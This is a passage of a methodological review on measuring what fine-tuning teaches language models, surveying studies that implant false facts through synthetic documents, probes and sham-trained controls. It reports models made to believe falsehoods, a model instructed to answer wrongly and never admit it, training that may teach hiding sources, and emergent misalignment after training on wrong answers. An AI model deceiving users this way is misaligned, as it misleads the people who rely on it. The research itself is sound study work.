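*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* examines which untrained facts a model gets wrong after learning a false one. The researchers built a graph of about 430,000 verified facts that link 100,000 entities, and used LoRA to teach four models false replacements, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. They then tested facts up to five links away that the model had answered correctly before the update, and counted how many it now got wrong.

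Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a tested fact, the models got 36% of the tested facts wrong after the update, ranging from 21% for Gemma-4-31B to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. All four models got facts with popular answers wrong more often, where a popular answer is one shared by many facts in the graph, such as "United States". Confusion between similar names explains few of the errors, because entities with nearly identical names had a failure rate of 64% but made up less than 1% of the pairs.

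All the tested facts had the same measured prior, one correct greedy answer, but they still reacted differently. Matching facts on such a coarse measure can therefore miss differences between them, which could also explain the result. Asked where an obscure company has its headquarters, a model that has learned nothing about the company may answer "United States" because that is the most common answer, and it will often be right. This default can't produce a correct answer of "Tuvalu". Among correctly answered facts, those with popular answers thus probably include more lucky guesses, and a guess should be easier to overturn than something the model has learned. The paper doesn't compare popular and rare facts that had the same probability before the update, a test that could separate popularity from weak belief.

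Popularity alone does not easily explain some of the paper's evidence. The researchers tried to protect the models by penalising any change in their answers to 100 other prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, this cut the average failure rate from 79.8% to 68.0% when the prompts had popular answers. But prompts with rare answers (71.6%) also worked better than randomly chosen ones (74.7%). If only popularity mattered, they should have worked worse.

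The result also seems to contradict *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, where fine-tuning could lead a model to overwrite its less popular knowledge. But that paper is about how well known the subject of a question is, whereas the later one is about how common the answer is. A question about the home country of an obscure American company has a little-known subject and a common answer, and both papers suggest that the model's belief about it is fragile.

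### When extreme beliefs move most

A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, examines how an item's prior affects its movement. The author trained two Llama-3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on SDF documents for three false claims: bad advice on baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and arithmetic whose results depend on location. The author measured belief with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates the probability that a statement is true. So the priors here are probe readings, not probabilities of answers.

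For each claim, the author wrote 20 "downstream" statements that the claim makes more likely, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated control statements. One downstream statement for the planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. One control statement was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The table gives the average reading before training and how much it changed.

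| Claim | Statements | 3B prior | 3B change | 8B prior | 8B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | Target | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.09 | +0.38 |
| Cakes | Downstream | 0.48 | +0.27 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Cakes | Negated | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Planet | Target | 0.94 | +0.05 | 0.85 | +0.09 |
| Planet | Downstream | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| Planet | Negated | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic | Target | 0.68 | +0.21 | 0.40 | +0.54 |
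| Arithmetic | Downstream | 0.64 | +0.10 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| Arithmetic | Negated | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

Readings taken only after training would have been misleading here, much as they were for the two invented teams. In the 8B model trained on the cake documents, the target rose by 0.38 to 0.47, while the downstream statements fell slightly to 0.45. The final readings alone would suggest that the model believed the claim and its consequences about equally. In the 3B model, the planet claim started at 0.94 and ended at 0.99, so the final reading alone would make a rise of 0.05 look like a great success.

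The comparison also depends on the scale. In the 3B model, the cake claim gained about ten times as many percentage points as the planet claim, but in log-odds the gains were 2.4 for the cake claim and 1.8 for the planet claim.

The control statements also moved in the 3B model but changed little in the 8B model. Statements with low readings before training rose the most, and statements with high readings fell the most. The rank correlation between prior and change averaged −0.67 for downstream statements and −0.39 for negations, while the controls showed no clear trend.

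One possible explanation is that training made the probe worse at telling true statements from false ones. If so, all readings should drift towards the middle, whatever the model believes. The post has some evidence of this from 40 plainly true or false statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China. In the 8B model, readings for the true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the documents, while those for the false ones stayed near zero. In the 3B model, readings for the true statements hardly changed, and those for the false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. When the author fitted a new probe to the trained models, the separation was still worse, so an outdated probe was not the cause.

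A rough calculation can show how much poorer separation explains. For each trained model, a straight line between the average changes for plainly false and plainly true statements gives a predicted change at any prior. For the cake documents in the 8B model, the predicted change for the downstream statements was −0.03 and the actual change was −0.02. For the planet documents, the predicted change was −0.10 and the actual change was −0.06. Poorer separation is therefore enough to account for the average changes in these two cases, and there is no sign that the belief spread. It can't explain the rises for arithmetic in the 8B model, where the predicted change was −0.09 but the downstream statements rose by 0.16, or for cakes in the 3B model, where the predicted change was +0.05 but they rose by 0.27.

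Poorer separation can explain a strong rank correlation more easily than large changes, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the changes. If every reading moved a hundredth of the way towards the middle, the rank correlation between starting reading and change would be −1. But poorer separation should produce the same trend in the controls, and they don't show it. This is evidence against poorer separation as the full explanation, though it is weaker evidence if the controls all started in a narrow range, where a trend would be hard to see.

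Regression to the mean is another candidate. The probe gives the same reading each time for the same model and statement, so there is no sampling luck. Still, an extreme reading may partly reflect some quirk of the wording that doesn't survive training. If readings are equally spread out before and after training, and correlate with each other at $r$, then the correlation between the prior and the change is

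$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

even if no belief has changed on average. Treating the post's rank correlations as ordinary ones, −0.39 requires an $r$ of about 0.70, which is believable. A value of −0.67 requires about 0.10, which would mean that training had scrambled the readings almost completely. Since the same scrambling should affect the controls, regression to the mean probably accounts for much of the trend among negations but not most of it among downstream statements.

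Ceiling and floor effects may explain the rest. A strong push towards "true" moves a statement with a prior of 0.1 much further than one with a prior of 0.9, and a strong push towards "false" moves the second much further than the first. Documents that make a claim's consequences more believable would therefore raise the downstream statements with low priors most and lower the negations with high priors most. The controls receive no push, so they would show no trend. This explanation fits the arithmetic results well, but not those for cakes and the planet in the 8B model, where the downstream statements fell slightly on average. If it is right, the finding is little evidence on whether confident beliefs are fragile, since low readings would move most simply because they had the most room.

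Other copies of the 8B model, trained on different text, could help settle the question. Separation between true and false statements stayed as good as before in the copies trained on travel bookings and general assistant conversations, but in the copy trained on maths problems the gap shrank by 0.13, almost as much as the average of 0.15 for the false facts. If the low readings on downstream statements also rise in the maths copy, the false documents were not needed to raise them.

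## Invented, recent and false facts as test material

The simplest way to avoid mistaking a model's prior belief for learning is to test facts whose prior is close to zero. The three main kinds are invented facts, events from after the model's training cutoff, and claims that contradict what it has already learned.

### Facts the model has never met

A model can't recall a newly invented fact, but it may still guess it. Zheng and colleagues' model, for example, did slightly better than chance on map questions with coded names. Obscure real facts can work almost as well. The six models in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* started at about 4% to 6% on facts from biomedical and academic databases.

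The same experiments show the main drawback, which is that a model can memorize new facts without being able to use them. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 facts, written as short questions and answers, and the models could then recall 97.4% to 99.8% of them. They also tested the models on "chaining" questions, which combine two facts. For example, the training data includes the facts that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and the chaining question is which drug targets the genes that embryos express. The models answered between 4.6% and 18.2% of these questions correctly, whereas a model that could combine any two facts it recalls would get roughly 95% right.

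The models did much better on "intersection" questions, answering 77.4% to 98.2% correctly, but these questions need less reasoning than they seem to. In one, the model must name the protein that carries both of two drugs. The training data names ALB as the carrier for each drug separately, so a model can answer by repeating what it learned about either one.

The table gives results for three of the models on the biomedical facts. For the columns marked "with steps", the researchers asked the model to write out two steps of reasoning before answering.

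| Model | Recall | Chaining | Chaining with steps | Intersection | Intersection with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 79.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 77.4% | 39.8% |

Writing out the steps helped with chaining, especially in the largest model, so part of the difficulty is combining two new facts without stating the first. But 39% is still far below the accuracy that the recall score would make possible. Jang and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason, which is that a model may recall a fact in the trained wording but not in another. The drop on intersection questions may be partly an artifact, because the scorer marked every reply without the label "Answer:" as wrong.

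Training on fewer facts at a time helped somewhat. Models each trained on only the facts behind a single question got 30% to 61% of chaining questions right. In the successful runs, the right answer came on average two to six epochs after the model could recall the facts, so a team that stops training as soon as recall is perfect could miss some of the benefit.

The researchers argue that the facts are in the weights but don't reach the layers that do the reasoning. To test this, they copied the model's internal representation of the first entity in a chaining question from one layer into another. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 44.0%. But they counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, which allows 784 attempts per question in a model with 28 layers. Copying in a representation from an unrelated question raised accuracy only to 15.0%,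 but that control had only 28 attempts per question, so the comparison is biased towards their explanation.

They also added a term to the training loss that pulls a middle layer's representation of the entity towards a later layer's. With the same training questions, the same model's chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Although most answers were still wrong, this result doesn't depend on a search and is better evidence that the facts were stored but poorly connected.

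It isn't clear how much of the problem comes from the facts being new. Each fact appeared in training as a question and answer, repeated over 50 epochs, and the researchers didn't run the same test on familiar facts. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents each and varied only the number of different prompts used to generate the documents. More varied documents made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. A team that uses invented facts should probably write many different documents about each one, and should test whether the model can use the fact as well as state it.

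### Events after the training cutoff

Recent news is more realistic material, since keeping a model up to date is a common reason to teach it facts. Nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts reports of events that happened after it, so a false report may also be plausible given that training.

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false claims into four categories, roughly from the most plausible to the least.

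| Category | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | None |
| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Contradicts news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
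| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The categories are rules of thumb, so a researcher still has to measure the prior of each claim. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility is a poor way to do this. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, the untrained model's ratings from 1 to 10 predicted SDF's success much less well than the probability the model gave to the false option.

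Like Wang and colleagues, they created false statements by negating surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the model often preferred the false versions before fine-tuning.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem by screening their facts. They wanted to train a model against beliefs it already held, so they needed facts where it believed the truth. They collected 20 candidates and used a truth probe on the untrained model to score statements of the true and false versions. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 means no preference. They kept the twelve facts that scored 0.75 or more. The other eight scored 0.4 or less, and all were events from after the model's training cutoff. Some of the twelve were general knowledge rather than news, such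 as facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues dropped the eight facts because the model had no true belief to overturn. Scores below 0.5 suggest that it leaned towards the false versions. Such facts could still be good material for teaching the truth. For example, documents could correctly report that a government fell when the model rates its survival as more likely. The new fact would then start from a low prior, and the team wouldn't have to teach the model anything false. The team would still have to check the prior with direct questions, and it should expect some spillover because Sun and colleagues found that surprising texts affect other answers more.

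### Claims the model knows to be false

False claims usually give the clearest baseline. Before fine-tuning, a model trained on thousands of recipes will almost never recommend baking a cake at 450°F, so there is little prior belief to mistake for learning.

*Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that average belief in its test claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training on documents that flagged the claims as false. Prior belief can't explain the final figure, because answers that already affirmed a claim before training could account for at most 2.5 of the 88.6 points. A general push towards agreement is also an unlikely explanation. If we treat the averages as a single item, the push would have to add 5.7 to the log-odds, enough to take an item from 50% to 99.7%. A model with that bias would agree with almost anything, and testing it on a few unrelated false claims would reveal the bias.

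The figures don't show what kind of belief the training produced. The model may have retained the claims but not the warnings, and may now use the claims like any other information it has learned. Or it may only have learned to produce a certain statement when a certain topic comes up, and would drop the statement if challenged. Both explanations are compatible with a belief rate of 88.6%.

A false claim also takes more training to implant than a plausible one. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to adopt a claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, belief in the subtle and before-cutoff claims was already high, while belief in the egregious ones kept rising with more documents. For the egregious claims, repeating a small set of documents worked less well than using a larger set. With the number of training steps held fixed, cutting the set from 40,000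 documents to 2,000 lowered belief in one of these claims from 80% to 50%. A team that uses the same number of documents for every claim may therefore be comparing a fully trained belief with one that more documents would strengthen.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for the quality that separates these cases. They tested whether an implanted claim generalizes to other tasks, survives challenges, and looks like a true statement in the model's activations. Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

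The generalization tests included practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, questions about consequences such as heat safety in bakery kitchens, and rough estimates such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained by SDF mostly used the implanted claims, but less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious.

The researchers also challenged the model more directly. In one test, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The model kept believing most of the claims, and those it gave up were mainly the egregious ones. The researchers then tried four ways of making a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer about six implanted claims, and none consistently reduced its belief.

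The researchers examined the activations with two kinds of probe. The first, trained to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true, but not the most egregious ones. For the second, stricter test, they implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, trained probes to separate true from false on every topic except one, and tested them on the topic left out. The implanted true claims served as a control, because without them a probe could succeed by recognising traces of the synthetic documents. These probes detected most of the false claims but missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims.

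The probe results are weak evidence that training instilled the claims about recent events most deeply, because a probe can only use knowledge that the model has. A model that never read about Indonesia's application has little in its activations to distinguish the false report from a true one. Probes might have missed some of these claims before training as well. The before-cutoff claims are better evidence, because the model's earlier training contradicted them and the probes still missed three.

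The claims that are easiest to implant deeply have the highest priors, which makes them the worst material for showing that training taught the model anything. Subtle claims and before-cutoff claims are probably the best compromise for many studies, if their measured priors are low.

A probe that detects an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it either. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. They suspect the probe partly relied on this difference, since it responded to how normal a statement seemed, among other things.

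### Follow-up questions have priors of their own

A model can have a prior near zero for a claim and still give many answers that fit the claim when asked about its consequences. Suppose a model recommends baking cakes at 450°F in 2% of its answers before training and 90% after. Researchers also ask what safety equipment a bakery needs, and a judge decides whether each answer better fits ovens at 450°F or 350°F. Sensible answers mention thick gloves and burn training at either temperature, so the judge might count 60% of the untrained model's answers as fitting the false claim. If this rises to 80% after training, the gain is 20 points, compared with 88 on the direct questions. Comparing only the final scores, 80% and 90%, could make it look as if the belief had carried over almost completely.

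Even before fine-tuning, the model's answers to Slocum and colleagues' indirect questions about the after-cutoff claims tended to fit the false versions. Those questions can't show much about generalization unless the researcher subtracts each question's baseline.

Other follow-up questions have a very low baseline. One false fact that Sutradhar and Roger used is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital sits. A model not trained on this false fact would almost never give a Himalayan altitude, so even a modest rise in such answers would be informative. Averaging the results for this question with those for one about bakery gloves would hide the difference in their baselines.

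How a study treats ambiguous answers also changes the baseline. Slocum and colleagues leave out answers the judge finds ambiguous, whereas Sutradhar and Roger calculate their rates over every combination of fact and question. Suppose that 20 of an untrained model's 100 answers fit the false claim, 20 fit the truth and 60 are ambiguous, and that training changes these numbers to 60, 20 and 20. If the researcher drops the ambiguous answers, belief rises 25 points, from 50% to 75%. If they count all the answers, it rises 40 points, from 20% to 60%. Either rule is defensible, so a report should give the number of ambiguous answers before and after training.

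### When training contradicts a belief

Resistance is one drawback of using false claims. Training on a false claim may also change the model's behaviour on questions unrelated to it.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. They then asked the trained models unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The training data contained wrong answers but nothing harmful, and general capability hardly changed. The trained models also gave inconsistent signs of what they believed, because they wrote wrong answers to new questions but still gave the true answers higher probability on multiple-choice questions.

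The researchers then used the twelve screened facts to study one false claim at a time, building two false datasets for each fact. The "instructed" dataset came from a model told to answer questions on the topic incorrectly and never admit it. The "immersive" dataset came from a model given a coherent account of a world where the claim was true. They removed the instructions and the account before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers. A third dataset gave the true version, as a control for the effects of training on such a narrow topic.

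After training on the instructed data, every model asserted its false claim, so a belief rate based on answers would hardly have differed between models. The truth probe's results did differ, and the models in which it still scored the true version well above the false one tended to give the most misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, with Pluto as an outlier.

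A correlation across twelve facts doesn't establish the cause. A claim that contradicts common knowledge might leave more of the old belief in place and also cause more misalignment, without one causing the other. Comparing the two false datasets is more informative because it keeps the fact the same. The immersive version caused less misalignment for all twelve facts on one set of questions. On the other set, it caused less for eleven and about the same amount for the twelfth. It also usually left the model rating the false claim above the truth.

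The two datasets differ in more than belief, however. A model told to be wrong may write slightly differently from one given a story to tell. A simple word-counting classifier told the datasets apart 89% of the time on facts it had trained on, but only 60% of the time on a new fact, where chance is 50%. There was therefore little vocabulary common across facts that could explain the effect. Subtler differences in tone remain possible.

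The experiments used question-and-answer training and didn't include SDF or events after the cutoff. SDF documents resemble the immersive data more than the instructed data, so the risk may be lower with SDF. Still, teaching a model an egregious claim may change its general behaviour, and therefore its answers to bystander items that seem completely unrelated to the claim.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

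Testing a model on a false fact it was never trained on helps show what training on a fact adds. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in a tag before its documents. They then put a new false fact in the tag and questioned the model about it. The new fact was never in the training data, so the model could act on it only because it was in the prompt and the model had learned to trust the tag.

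On simple questions, they report that the belief rate rises from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Their rule is not to count answers that name the prompt as the source, but these figures may include some, because an appendix that explicitly excludes such answers gives lower rates of 54% for 100 facts and 76% for 4,000. Either way, a model can have a high belief rate on simple questions without the fact being in its weights.

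Indirect questions didn't separate the methods well either. When asked for consequences and rough estimates, the tag-trained model used most kinds of false fact nearly as often as a model trained on the particular fact by SDF. The exception was after-cutoff facts, which the model tended to attribute to the prompt because it had no knowledge of the events. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed about 90% of the facts on simple questions after training on 1,000 or more, but it followed them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

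The researchers also challenged the model by telling it twice that it was wrong. They counted a belief as held only if the model asserted it at both the start and the end. The original model, with the fact in its prompt, held 0.6% of the false facts, and the tag-trained model held 47%. The gap therefore reflects how often each model accepted the facts initially as well as how firmly it held them. Rewarding the model for following facts without mentioning the prompt raised the figure to 55%, though the researchers warn that this may have taught it to hide its source. SDF did better than either version, which is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' finding that beliefs from an ordinary prompt tend to collapse in a debate.

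Sutradhar and Roger also tested facts from two public datasets, this time controlling for the model's prior belief. From 300 candidates in each dataset, they kept only false claims that the original model rejected without the tag, then chose 25 that were clearly false and well formed. The tag-trained model followed these less often than the researchers' own facts, so its success may have depended partly on the style of the facts it was trained on.

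SDF produced firmer beliefs but also affected unrelated items more. The researchers asked about 24 invented things, such as the mineral orrenite, that had nothing to do with the training documents. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8% that they were real. This rose to 34.3% after SDF on a single fact, averaged over 25 models, and to 11.6% for the tag-trained model. Confidence in real things stayed at about 95% throughout, so the models mainly became more likely to accept invented names.

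The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten at each layer. Just after a false fact in the tag, the count averaged 0.53 for the original model and 0.01 for the tag-trained model, which is about the same as for a true fact. This suggests that the tag-trained model didn't represent the fact as false.

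But the signal also weakened without the tag. For other false statements in an ordinary system prompt, the count was 1.74 in the original model and only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Training had made the models less likely to register false statements in a system prompt as false, so some of the drop for tagged facts may come from this. The tag still made a difference, since putting the same statements inside it lowered the count to 0.01 or less.

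## Comparison models and the calculation of what was learned

Suppose a team writes documents about votes in 40 invented towns, half of which approve a proposal and half of which reject it. The team also makes up results for 40 similar votes in other towns, which no document mentions, and uses them as bystander items. When calculating belief rates, the team counts a hedge such as "I have no information about that" as a failure to give the team's result. The original model hedges in about a fifth of its answers and otherwise guesses, so its belief rates are 40% for the targets and 41% for the bystanders.

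The team trains one copy of the model on the documents and another, the sham-trained model, on the same documents with the results cut out.

| Model | Target before | Target after | Bystander before | Bystander after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40% | 85% | 41% | 50% |
| Sham-trained | 40% | 52% | 41% | 51% |

The raw score of 85% measures how the trained model answers, which may be enough for someone who only wants to use the model. The team also wants to know how much of the 85% came from the results in the documents.

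### The untouched model

As before, $T$ is the target score and $B$ the bystander score, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. The before-after gain is

$$T_1 - T_0 = 85 - 40 = 45$$

points. This removes the prior as an explanation, since the original model already had its 40% before it saw any document. The gain still includes every other change that training made. A model that learned nothing about the votes but stopped hedging would rise from 40% to 50% by guessing, so as many as 10 of the 45 points may have nothing to do with the results.

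Similar training on any text can produce nearly all of the change seen after fine-tuning. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a model on false capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another on the same rows of text with the true capitals. On MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions, the false copy scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the truthful copy, a difference whose 95% interval included zero. About 4.1 of the 4.4 points therefore came from training that the two copies had in common, not from the false facts. In a second pair of models, trained on a fact about the spleen, the false copy scored 8.0 points below the original and 0.2 below the truthful copy.

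### The sham-trained model

With $T^S$ for the sham-trained model's target score, the gain over sham is

$$T_1 - T_1^S = 85 - 52 = 33$$

The difference between the two copies is the most direct estimate of the causal effect of the results. It doesn't require a pre-test, because both copies started as the same model and the 40% starting rate cancels. It also removes the effects of reduced hedging, a new answer format, familiarity with the towns, and any hints about the result in the rest of the documents.

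How much the comparison removes depends on how closely the sham text resembles the real text. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) studied whether small code models can learn to repair their own errors. It compared an adapter trained on 1,964 pairs of tasks and errors with a placebo adapter trained on the same number of pairs, reshuffled so that the tasks and errors no longer matched. The training objective and settings were identical. In an earlier pilot, the placebo had also lacked the task itself, so a difference between the adapters could have come from either change.

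*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses two controls of this kind. One keeps the training prompts and randomises the choices the model learns to make. The stricter one keeps exactly the same collection of chosen words and matches the prompts for difficulty, but its choices differ from the real training data on half the prompts. This stricter control rules out the possibility that the model only learned which words are common.

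The team could do something similar by shuffling the results among its 40 towns. Every word would then appear as often as before, but the shuffled documents would train the copy on the wrong result for about half the towns. Cutting the results out avoids this but leaves the documents without any sentences about who won. A compromise is to cut out the target results and add the results of votes in other towns.

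Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) give a reason to prefer a sham corpus that teaches something in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained models towards 24 traits, such as sycophancy and caring about the user, and measured how training on one trait changed the others. As a null baseline, they trained three copies of each of three models on data built in the same way but aimed at "nothing in particular". They converted each answer's score to log-odds before averaging, then divided by the standard deviation. On this scale, the null training lowered Qwen3.5-9B's care for the user by 0.34 and raised its tendency to claim sentience by 0.15. Training on the other traits changed them by −0.99 and +0.72 on average.

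The null runs moved the model in the same direction as real training, but by much less. Across all three models, the null shifts and the average shifts from real training had a rank correlation of 0.46. The null shifts may have been smaller because data with nothing particular to teach changes the weights less. If the same is true of facts, a team using a bland sham corpus would count some side effects of ordinary fact training as learning. A sham corpus with equally surprising facts about other towns should reduce this error.

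*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* shows how large a null effect can be on one answer. The researchers trained adapters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from one of six beliefs about oneself, which were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these. They gave the models a questionnaire in which every item offers six replies, one for each belief. As a control, they trained adapters on emotionally neutral replies to the same events.

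In the three models tested this way, the neutral adapters chose the "worthy" reply 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points more often than the original models did. The adapters trained on "worthy" reactions chose it another 5.0 to 16.7 points more often than the neutral ones. In a before-and-after comparison, both increases would have been attributed to the "worthy" reactions. For every belief and every training seed, the belief adapter chose the belief it was trained on more often than the neutral adapter did, so the belief training had an effect beyond that of the neutral training.

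However, subtracting the neutral adapter did not change the average gains over all six beliefs, which were 22.0, 19.2 and 18.9 points either way. This is because the model picks one reply per item, so the six shares always add up to 100%, and any share that neutral training adds to "worthy" must come from the other beliefs. In the town votes, half the results are approvals and half are rejections, so a general push towards either answer would also largely cancel out in the average.

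Subtracting a control can also make an estimate larger. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), training on text about animal welfare reduced a model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on such text from 11.9 to 8.4. The perplexity of a copy trained on control text rose to 12.4. The improvement is 3.5 compared with the original model and 4.0 compared with the control.

### Bystanders with the same prior

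A team that can afford only one training run can use bystander items instead. The difference-in-differences is

$$(T_1 - T_0) - (B_1 - B_0) = 45 - 9 = 36$$

Subtracting the change on bystander items from the change on target items removes any effect that moved both equally, such as the drop in hedging. It doesn't remove changes that affect only the towns in the documents. Training on thousands of articles about Orsholm may make a model more likely to give a definite answer about Orsholm than about Fellbrook, and the articles may contain clues to the result without stating it.

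The sham-trained model provides a way to check for such changes. Its targets rose by 12 points and its bystanders by 10, so its own difference-in-differences is 2 points, although its documents contained no results. Subtracting this from 36 leaves 34. The same number comes from correcting the gain over sham for the bystanders:

$$(T_1 - T_1^S) - (B_1 - B_1^S) = 33 - (50 - 51) = 34$$

Here the correction removes drift that happened to differ between the two training runs. The sham-trained model ended 1 point higher on votes that neither model had read about, perhaps because it was slightly more likely to answer in general. Comparing the targets alone therefore slightly understated the effect of the results.

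| Estimate | Calculation | Points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 85 | 85 | How often does the model now give the trained answer? |
| Before-after gain | 85 − 40 | 45 | How much did fine-tuning as a whole change the target answers? |
| Difference-in-differences | 45 − 9 | 36 | How much more did the targets change than similar facts outside the documents? |
| Gain over sham | 85 − 52 | 33 | How much did the results add to the rest of the documents? |
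| Gain over sham, corrected for bystanders | 33 − (−1) | 34 | How much did they add, after allowing for general drift that differed between the runs? |

The last estimate needs the weakest assumptions, but it isn't always the best choice, because it combines four post-training scores that each have some error. If the errors are independent, with a standard error of 3 points each, the gain over sham has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points and the corrected version has one of $3\sqrt{4} = 6$ points. The correction helps only when targets and bystanders in the same run drift together. With a gap of 1 point between the bystander scores, the correction may add more noise than it removes, and the team should report both estimates.

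In log-odds, and treating each group as a single item, the difference-in-differences is

$$\left(\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right) - \left(\ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} - \ln\frac{0.41}{0.59}\right) = 2.14 - 0.36 = 1.78$$

Comparing this with the 36 points requires an estimate of where the target would have ended without the results. Adding 0.36 to its starting log-odds of −0.41 gives −0.04 after rounding, which is a belief rate of 49%. The calculation in percentage points also gives 49% (40 + 9). The two scales agree because the target and bystander priors were almost equal. If the bystander prior had been 90%, near the ceiling, the same increase in log-odds would have raised the bystanders by only 3 points, and the estimate in percentage points would have been 42 instead of 36.

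### Assigning facts at random

Bystanders with the same prior as the targets can still differ from them in other ways, as the experiments on surprising texts and popular answers showed. The team can mostly avoid this by inventing all 80 votes first and then randomly choosing 40 to put in the documents. Any difference between the groups is then due to chance and shrinks as the number of facts grows.

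Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, work out what this buys. They study pretraining and define memorisation as the causal effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. If chance decides which texts go into the training data, they prove that a plain difference between the groups after training is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. For the town votes, this is

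$$T_1 - B_1 = 85 - 50 = 35$$

Difference-in-differences gives 36 because it also removes the 1-point gap that the draw left between the priors. It is unbiased under a weaker assumption, parallel trends, as long as training has no effect before it happens. A team running a fine-tuning study can meet the second condition by testing the original model.

Lesci and colleagues also show that difference-in-differences usually has less sampling error. Suppose belief rates vary across facts with the same variance $\sigma^2$ before and after training, and that the two scores of a fact have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the change is then

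$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

which is below $\sigma^2$ whenever $\rho$ is above 0.5. With a standard deviation of 30 points and 40 facts in each group, the plain difference has a standard error of 6.7 points. Subtracting the priors reduces it to 4.2 if $\rho$ is 0.8, but raises it to 8.5 if $\rho$ is 0.2. A low correlation is quite possible here, because training that works well may lift every target to about the same level regardless of where it started.

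*Writability and the Pathway* (2026) trained on the first 50 facts in a file of 100 invented ones, such as the founding year of a place called Altherion, and kept the last 50 as controls. This is close to random assignment but not equivalent, because a language model asked for 100 inventions may start with the most natural ones, which would make the first half easier to guess or learn. Shuffling the file before splitting it would easily remove this worry.

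Roth and Sant'Anna found that random assignment has another advantage: the choice of scale stops mattering. But it can't prevent spillover, where training on one item affects the outcome for another. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) discuss designs that use different pieces of training data in one run as the treated and untreated groups. These designs assume there is no spillover. König and colleagues call this assumption "strained" because all the items share the same weights, and they note that researchers have paid it little attention.

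The team can look for spillover by comparing the bystanders across models. The bystanders ended at 50% in the trained model and 51% in the sham-trained one, so on average the results of the target votes apparently didn't affect them. The team should also check single items, since rises and falls can cancel out in an average. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, includes another kind of check. The researchers trained its main models on several types of inserted text at once. They also trained three smaller models on only one type each, to see whether the types interfered with one another.

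König and colleagues point out another limit, which is that averaging across items does not show the effect for each item. If the team wants to know whether the model learned the Orsholm result in particular, 39 other votes help little.

### Training a second copy on a rival answer

For a single fact, the team can train another copy on documents that state a different answer. Call the original results A and the reversed results B. The team takes the documents, swaps every approval for a rejection and every rejection for an approval, and trains a third copy on them. After training on A, the model gives the A results in 85% of its answers. After training on B, it gives them in 12%. The difference is

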